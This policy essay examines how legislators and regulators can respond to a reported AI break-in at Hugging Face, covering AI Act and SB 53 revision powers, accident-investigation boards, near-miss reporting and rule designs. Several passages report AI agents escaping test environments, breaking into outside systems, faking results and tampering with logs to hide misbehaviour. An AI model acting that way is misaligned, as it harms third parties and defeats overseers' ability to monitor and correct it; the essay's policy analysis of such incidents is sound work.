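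McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules produced about three quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation, and that particulate controls produced 90% of that share. Together these imply that particulate controls produced about two thirds of the total, though both estimates are very uncertain. The EPA might also have made the same changes without compulsory reviews, and nobody can observe whether it would have. Each review covers a pollutant already on the list, so reviews alone will not lead the EPA to a dangerous chemical that nobody has listed.

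### What the AI laws allow officials to change

The AI Act and California's SB 53 both provide for revision, but each leaves out a definition that caused trouble after the Hugging Face break-in.

| Provision | How it can change |
|---|---|
| AI Act: list of high-risk uses | The Commission reviews it every year and can amend it by delegated act |
| AI Act: computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can amend it by delegated act |
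| AI Act: list of prohibited practices | The Commission reviews it every year, but only new legislation can change it |
| AI Act: definition of a serious incident | Only new legislation can change it |
| SB 53: definitions of the models and developers covered | A state department makes yearly recommendations, but only the legislature can act on them |
| SB 53: definition of a critical safety incident | Only the legislature can change it, and no yearly recommendation is required |

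A delegated act is a measure the Commission uses to change less essential parts of an EU law. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, either institution can block such an act within three months and can extend that period by another three. They gave the Commission most of its powers to adopt these acts for five years from August 2024, after which the powers continue automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Opponents therefore have to act to end the powers, whereas a sunset clause would normally end them by default.

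The Commission's power to change the computing threshold could fix one weakness of rules written in advance. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less training, the Commission can lower the threshold or add other indicators of capability. But it can't change the Act's general definitions by delegated act, so it can't use one to add its non-binding guidance on cyberattacks by models to the definition of a serious incident.

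The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) criticises the existing powers to update the Act. It describes delegated acts as slow and often politicised in practice, and objects that nobody continuously monitors the Act's effects. The Commission also decides how to revise the Act, so problems that national authorities notice have to go through the Commission.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, is more optimistic. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which helped shape the Act's rules on general-purpose models. He points to the code of practice, which lets officials update what they expect of developers without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and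 security.

SB 53 gives officials less power. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general change these definitions directly. In the final law, the legislature has to adopt any change.

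The factors that the department must consider also favour the existing approach. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says they include whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on capability might track danger better than one based on computing power. But developers would find it harder to tell in advance whether the law will cover them, because they can't measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and the test would probably be less simple.

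The department closed its first round of public comments on 1 June 2026, more than six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the commenters did not know about it. The department's staff can still consider the incident, because the law requires them to assess recent developments.

### The Digital Omnibus

The first major revision of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, was an ordinary law that the Parliament and the Council had to pass, and it used none of these special powers. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and the law's entry into force to 27 July 2026. That was six days before many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

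The legislators said they postponed those high-risk duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. They had learned about preparations for the rules, but nobody could know whether the duties reduced harm, because the duties had not taken effect.

The Omnibus made many other changes. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which products count as high-risk. They strengthened the AI Office's power to supervise companies and allowed it to set up an EU-wide sandbox. They also added the ban on nudification tools, citing the Act's yearly review of prohibited practices, but the Grok scandal prompted the ban more than the scheduled review did.

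Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which criticizes the Act as too demanding, describes the changes as more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. The Omnibus nevertheless shows that ordinary legislation can be fairly quick. It took just over eight months, while a delegated act can spend six months in the objection period alone, on top of the time the Commission takes to draft it. The approaching deadline probably helped, though, and lawmakers would have no such deadline for updating an outdated definition.

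### Who controls the revisions?

A body with the power to revise a rule is an obvious target for lobbying. McCray and colleagues found that all five of their programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. The AI Act does something similar with its panel of 60 independent experts, who are not allowed to have ties to AI providers.

Separation helps only if politicians leave the experts in place. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists on particle pollution, and in 2020 it kept the existing limits. The next administration dismissed the agency's whole committee of air-quality advisers in 2021 and tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024. In November 2025, after another change of administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down the new limit. An expert body would be harder to capture if its members served fixed terms and no single official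 could remove them.

Expert staff are scarce too. Uuk reports that the AI Office has more than 125 employees, including lawyers and economists, to supervise some of the world's richest companies. Funding can also run out after a programme has begun. The nutrition reviews took place about every five years until government agencies stopped funding them steadily, and then became irregular. Charging the industry for reviews would help, as would automatic triggers, which need fewer staff once designed, but regulators would still need people who can tell whether a company's test results are credible.

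US courts are a further constraint. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, but the Court considered such views especially useful when the agency had held them consistently since soon after the law passed. An agency that changes its reading as it learns may therefore find that judges give the new reading less weight.

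*Loper Bright* makes it riskier to stretch an old law to cover AI, as the Federal Communications Commission did when it applied the 1991 telephone law to AI voices. In 2025, in a dispute over the same law, the Supreme Court held that district judges did not have to follow the agency's interpretation. But *Loper Bright* still allows adaptive rules if Congress writes them clearly. The Court accepted that a law can expressly give an agency discretion, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A statute that lets an official change a computing threshold on stated evidence is therefore much safer than one that refers to "powerful AI" and leaves the agency to interpret the phrase. Courts may still demand especially clear authority for decisions of great economic importance, such as halting a model's development.

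Companies may find it hard to plan for rules that change. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024) warn in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* that the Act's flexible mechanisms may make it less predictable. Publishing the trigger for a stricter rule reduces the problem, because developers can see how close they are to it. Ordinary legislation can also be unpredictable. Companies preparing for the Act's high-risk duties, due in August 2026, could not be certain of a postponement until the Council approved it on 29 June.

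Officials may also use revision mainly to weaken rules, since companies have more money and patience for technical consultations than the public does. The Omnibus gives this fear some support, because it delayed or softened several duties and let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where other EU laws already offer equivalent protection. But it also added a ban, and the air-quality reviews led to both stricter and looser limits. Whether revision strengthens or weakens a rule depends partly on how legislators write the power to revise it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials could only raise the computing threshold. Congress could instead let them lower it quickly on evidence of danger and require a public review before they raised it.

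## How can lawmakers respond to the first incident without fixing on it?

Lawmakers can investigate an incident before they legislate, or they can write a law that doesn't depend on predicting how the next one will happen. Investigating takes time, and the public may lose interest. A law general enough to cover unexpected incidents gives officials or courts broad powers, which they may use badly. Lawmakers can also pass a limited measure at once and a fuller law after an inquiry, but then something has to make them return to the issue.

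### Investigate before legislating

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). After an airliner crashes in the United States, the airline must preserve the wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena documents and testimony. It lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions contribute technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers. It usually publishes the basic facts within about a month, then takes a year or two to determine the probable cause and recommend changes.

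The board can't make rules or punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and can reject the board's recommendations, though the government has to reply to them. Litigants can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people have less to lose by being frank with investigators. The board also has no rules of its own to defend, so it can criticise the regulator.

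Six weeks after the collision near Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended closing one helicopter route whenever planes were using certain runways, and the government agreed. In its full findings, released a year after the crash, the board went much further and blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a landing path and for failing to act on data and earlier warnings.

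Nobody has this role for AI. Many authorities are looking into the Hugging Face break-in, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*). But prosecutors and consumer regulators mainly want to know whether a company broke the law. The Senate inquiry began with a letter of 16 questions, according to IAPP. The letter relies on the company to describe its own conduct.

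Arnold and Llerena, of LawAI, want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and hire outside experts. To protect developers, it could investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, and it would have to limit each investigation to the incident that prompted it.

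That last limit could encourage an overfit rule. The Kemeny commission's report on Three Mile Island was valuable because it covered how companies trained people and shared warnings, as well as the stuck valve. An investigator who may ask only how OpenAI's models got out of a test might never learn whether the company checks if its models would help with biological weapons. Congress could keep the compulsory powers limited to the incident but let the investigator recommend changes on any issue they come across.

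### Could investigators get access to the models?

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks AI investigators need to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how they influenced the model. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is quicker than most NTSB investigations.

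An AI incident is in one respect easier to investigate than a crash, because investigators can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times. But they can do this only if the developer has kept that version of the model, the test environment and the logs. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, so a duty to preserve evidence that began only when a company noticed an incident could come too late. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute, because they rely on volunteers and usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

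The models can also tamper with the evidence, a problem flight recorders don't have. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system. A developer could reduce this risk by sending logs to a computer that the model can't reach.

Companies will object that this access exposes trade secrets. An AI investigator could partly address this by publishing findings about a model without releasing its weights or training data, just as the NTSB may publish transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the recordings themselves. Without legal powers, investigators have to accept whatever access the company offers. OpenAI, for example, let outsiders see only 18 days of activity.

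### Objections to an AI accident board

Air crashes are nearly always accidents, and everyone involved wants to prevent the next one. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, doubted in SC Magazine that the same was true of cyberattacks, which are usually meant to do harm. A break-in by a model under test falls between the two. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but it may face lawsuits and has reason to prefer some explanations to others.

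Nguyen and colleagues have a related worry, that an inquiry into why a model misbehaved may distract from what managers decided and "risk building the company's defense for it". METR's list does lean towards questions about the model. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked about management in his letter to OpenAI, including when the company's safety committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, likewise wants Congress to look for systemic failures. An accident board can investigate both technical causes and management decisions, as the NTSB did when it criticised the FAA's management of helicopter routes, but its staff would need to understand companies as well as models.

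A review board's independence is hard to secure by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major hacks, had no subpoena power. It still published a report in 2024 that severely criticized Microsoft, but the next administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a new proposal for such a body. Congress could give its members fixed terms, but that might not be enough. NTSB members have fixed terms, and President Trump still dismissed the board's vice chairman in May 2025.

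A more modest version needs no new federal agency. StateScoop describes a framework for Utah under which companies that join the state's regulatory sandbox would pledge to publish the findings of investigations, as the NTSB does. But the pledge would cover only the companies that sign it, and they would still run the investigations themselves.

### Collect near misses

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and barely cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

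The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong in their own words. Analysts remove anything that identifies the person, send alerts about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database. The FAA pays for the system but NASA runs it, because pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

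The system helps guard against overfitting because it collects reports of events that did no harm, which are far more numerous than crashes, and because its free-form descriptions let analysts notice problems that have no category yet. If AI companies only had to report whether a model had broken into anything, their reports would reveal little about other kinds of problems.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend a similar mixture for AI, with reporting compulsory at first only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser ones. They fear that a broad duty to report would discourage honest reports or overwhelm officials with poor ones. FAS's *Emerging Technology* proposes a voluntary hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that would keep reports confidential.

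But a voluntary system can miss what a company most wants to hide. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the hacking failures of summer 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it before OpenAI did. The argument fits near misses better, because they leave no victim to complain. Congress could therefore require companies to report a few observable events even when no harm results, as LawAI proposes for California, and leave all other reporting voluntary.

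Some evidence already suggests that this would have helped. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments, and others had faked results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. Lawmakers who read the report would have had dozens of examples instead of one. But METR was studying only misbehaving agents, so lawmakers would have learned little from the examples about people who misuse an obedient model.

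Confidentiality is also harder to promise in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an anonymous report could have come from many of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the details of an unusual incident might identify the company to others in the industry. The operator of an AI incident-reporting system might have to publish patterns and warnings but keep most individual reports private.

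Incident reports help only if somebody acts on them. Records from before the collision near Washington include 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions they were much closer. The FAA had this data but did not move the helicopter route. A reporting law for AI should name an official who must review the reports and respond publicly to any pattern in them.

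### Prepare bills and staff in advance

Legislators often respond to an incident by passing a proposal that already exists, so they can improve the eventual law by preparing better proposals beforehand. For example, in April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, two US Treasury officials wrote a short plan called "Break the Glass". It compared several ways to rescue the banking system, including buying banks' bad mortgage assets and buying shares in the banks themselves. The Treasury preferred to buy the assets, and in September it asked Congress for $700 billion to do so. By mid-October, officials had decided that the banks needed capital more urgently. They could switch to buying shares because Congress had defined the assets broadly enough to include them.

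The plan's drafters had considered more than one response, and the law let officials change course when their first choice looked wrong. This is better preparation than a single polished bill. Legislators working on AI could do the same by drafting separate provisions for different dangers, with shared powers to investigate and require reports. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had partly done this, since they already had a larger draft to work from. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that members of both parties formed a caucus in November to work on AI safety legislation.

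Drafting bills before an incident favours organisations with the money to do it. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. A company may have sensible ideas, and it knows its own models better than Congress does, but a legislator who needs a text quickly and has only the industry's draft will probably start from that. A prepared bill can also address the wrong problem, as the Kill Switch Act does, so sponsors should test it against the new incident and several other harms before they introduce it.

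Training staff is less likely to be wasted effort than drafting a law, because trained staff are useful whatever happens. Three days before the Hugging Face disclosure, Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complained that the government had no reliable way to measure the risk of a frontier model and no agreed process for acting on it. The June order against Anthropic's models covered only foreign nationals, but the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Weeks later the government still had not officially explained why it issued the order.

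Bailey wants officials to agree in advance on a severity scale with a set response for each level. They would also settle who decides, what evidence is required and what right of appeal exists. This would reduce improvisation, but the scale he points to resembles the one that security experts use for software flaws. It works better for hacking than for a model that gives dangerous advice to a disturbed teenager, so a government that adopted it could end up well prepared for another Mythos but not for most other kinds of incident.

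Bailey also wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. Gailmard and colleagues note that its predecessor had a budget of $10 million for 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Legislators may not want to pay for experts before an incident, just as they neglected to fund disaster prevention.

### Legislate in two steps

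Britain's response to the Piper Alpha disaster is a good precedent for acting twice. Explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Gas from pipelines connecting it to other platforms fed the fire. In 1989, while the judge Lord Cullen was still leading a public inquiry, the government introduced a narrow rule, closely fitted to the accident, that required emergency shutdown valves on such pipelines.

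Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them. Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of every offshore installation to produce a "safety case", a document showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them. The operator had to look for its own failure modes, so the regulator did not need to predict them. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety out of the energy department, which had been promoting oil production. British waters have not had another platform disaster on that scale, although improved technology and an eventual decline in production may also be part of the reason.

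Congress could follow the same order for AI. A first law might require developers to isolate tests of hacking ability, preserve the records of any escape, and give an investigator access to those records. These duties are fairly cheap, address a failure that has already happened several times, and produce evidence for the second law. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a similar sequence after each incident. A government agency would first coordinate emergency containment if necessary, then investigate the cause with extensive access to the model to strengthen defences.

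The second step may never happen. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for several months and a presidential commission investigated. The commission reported in January 2011 and asked Congress for, among other things, a much higher limit on companies' liability. Regulators tightened the drilling rules under their existing powers, but the general reform that needed legislation did not pass, and in 2012 the commission's former members gave Congress a D for its response.

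A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually count on carrying out the second step, but an American president often can't. The first law should therefore make the second step more likely. Congress could set a deadline for the inquiry and a date for voting on its recommendations, or it could set the narrow duties to expire so that legislators have to return to the subject. It could also authorise an agency to write the broader rules once the inquiry has reported, which would avoid a second vote but give the agency more power.

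### Choose a rule that needs less guessing

The design of a rule affects how much its authors have to know about the next incident. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What legislators have to guess | Main weakness | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on specified conduct | Which act or capability will cause harm | Misses anything not on the list | No tests of hacking ability on computers connected to the internet |
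| General duty of care | Which kinds of harm matter | Companies may not know what "reasonable" means until a court or regulator decides | Take reasonable care to prevent models from seriously harming outsiders |
| Liability | Who will be able to sue, and whether the company can pay | Acts mainly through the threat of paying after the harm | Pay for damage a model does to outsiders |
| Regulation of the developer as an entity | Which companies will be dangerous | Misses a small company with a dangerous model | Large AI companies must assess and manage all serious risks from their work |

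A ban is the easiest of these rules to understand and enforce. It makes sense when an act is clearly dangerous and has few legitimate uses, or when a single failure would be so harmful that lawmakers shouldn't wait to learn from one.

The best evidence for a general duty comes from British workplaces. By the early 1970s Britain had hundreds of detailed safety regulations, many of them written in response to particular dangers, and a committee under Lord Robens concluded that there was too much law. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required employers to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable. Deaths of employees at work have since fallen by more than 80%. Much of that fall would have happened anyway as people moved from mines and factories to offices, but the Act did not need rewriting for each new machine. The Act depended on an inspectorate with enough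 experience to say what was reasonable. Nobody has that experience with frontier AI yet, so a general duty of care would be vague at first.

Strict liability requires lawmakers to foresee even less about how harm will occur, because the company pays whatever the cause. It fails when the damage exceeds the company's assets. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused a disaster costing $1 trillion, it could pay at most 5% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it much too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would raise that share, but insurers have little past experience to base prices on.

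Entity-based regulation, like banking supervision, applies to a company because of the company's own characteristics. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed it for AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. This approach covers tests, internal use and new training methods without lawmakers having to define a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties are a step toward it. But a spending threshold might miss a company that builds a strong model cheaply, as DeepSeek did with R1.

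Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that an intervention is likely to work better if policymakers identify precisely the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. This seems to conflict with writing general rules, but drafters can do both if they are precise about the harm and leave the mechanism open. For example, "A developer must prevent its models from entering other people's computers without permission" names an actor and a harm. It covers a model that escapes through a software proxy, one that steals a password, and one that uses a method nobody has thought of. It would not cover pathogens, so a law needs either several such duties or a general one as well.

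Legislators can also combine designs, using a short ban to deal with the failure that has just occurred, entity-based duties to make companies look for other failures, and liability to encourage them to take the search seriously.

### Will waiting mean getting nothing?

The best argument against this patience is that attention fades, and the congressional response to the collision near Washington was nearly an example. The NTSB had explained the crash by January 2026, but *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in July the board's chair was still urging Congress to end a months-long standoff. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) describes competing measures in the House and the Senate. On 7 December lawmakers announced a bill to equip all military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace with systems that help pilots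 locate nearby aircraft, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (AP, 2026) reports. The opportunity to legislate therefore lasted almost two years, but the crash killed 67 people, whose families can keep pressing Congress, and the break-in at Hugging Face left no bereaved families to do that.

Passing a broad law immediately carries the opposite risk. A week after the attacks of September 2001, President Bush signed an authorisation for military force whose main clause was 60 words long. Only one member of Congress had voted against it. The authorisation was not overfit to the attacks, since later presidents used it in many countries and against groups that did not exist in 2001. Critics object to this broad use, but repeated attempts to repeal or replace the authorisation have failed. A law that let officials halt any AI system they considered dangerous could also be used far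 more widely than first intended and be hard to repeal.

As an invented example, suppose that a narrow law passed now would prevent 30% of each year's harm from AI, and that a broad law passed after an 18-month inquiry would prevent 60%. Over ten years, the narrow law would prevent 10 × 0.3, or 3 years' worth of harm. The broad law would prevent 8.5 × 0.6, or 5.1 years' worth, if it passes. Waiting is therefore better than passing the narrow law now only if the broad one has more than about a 59% chance of passing.

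If Congress passes the narrow law first and tries to pass the broad one later, it prevents the same 3 years' worth, plus another 2.55 (8.5 × 0.3) if the broad law passes. But the first law may make legislators feel they have finished, which would make the broad one less likely to pass. Suppose the broad law would have an 80% chance of passing if Congress waited for it instead. Waiting would then prevent about 4.1 years' worth on average (0.8 × 5.1). Acting in two steps is still better unless the narrow law cuts the broad law's chance of passing to below about 42%.

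A broad law passed immediately would prevent 6 years' worth of harm if it were well designed. But suppose a badly designed one would add a net 20% of a year's harm every year. If the second step has an even chance of passing, the two-step route would prevent about 4.3 years' worth of harm on average. The immediate broad law beats that only if the chance of bad design is below about 22%. Being able to correct the law matters more in this example than getting it right the first time, because if Congress could be relied on to turn a bad law into a good one after three years, the immediate law would be better as long as the chance of bad design was below about 72%.

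Attention to AI has also lasted longer than attention to a single accident usually does, because the incidents keep coming and the technology keeps changing. This makes waiting less risky than it was after the Deepwater Horizon spill. But nobody can count on that attention lasting. Supporters of a fuller law will have the most bargaining power while the narrow one is still before Congress, so they should insist then on the inquiry, its powers and its reporting deadline.
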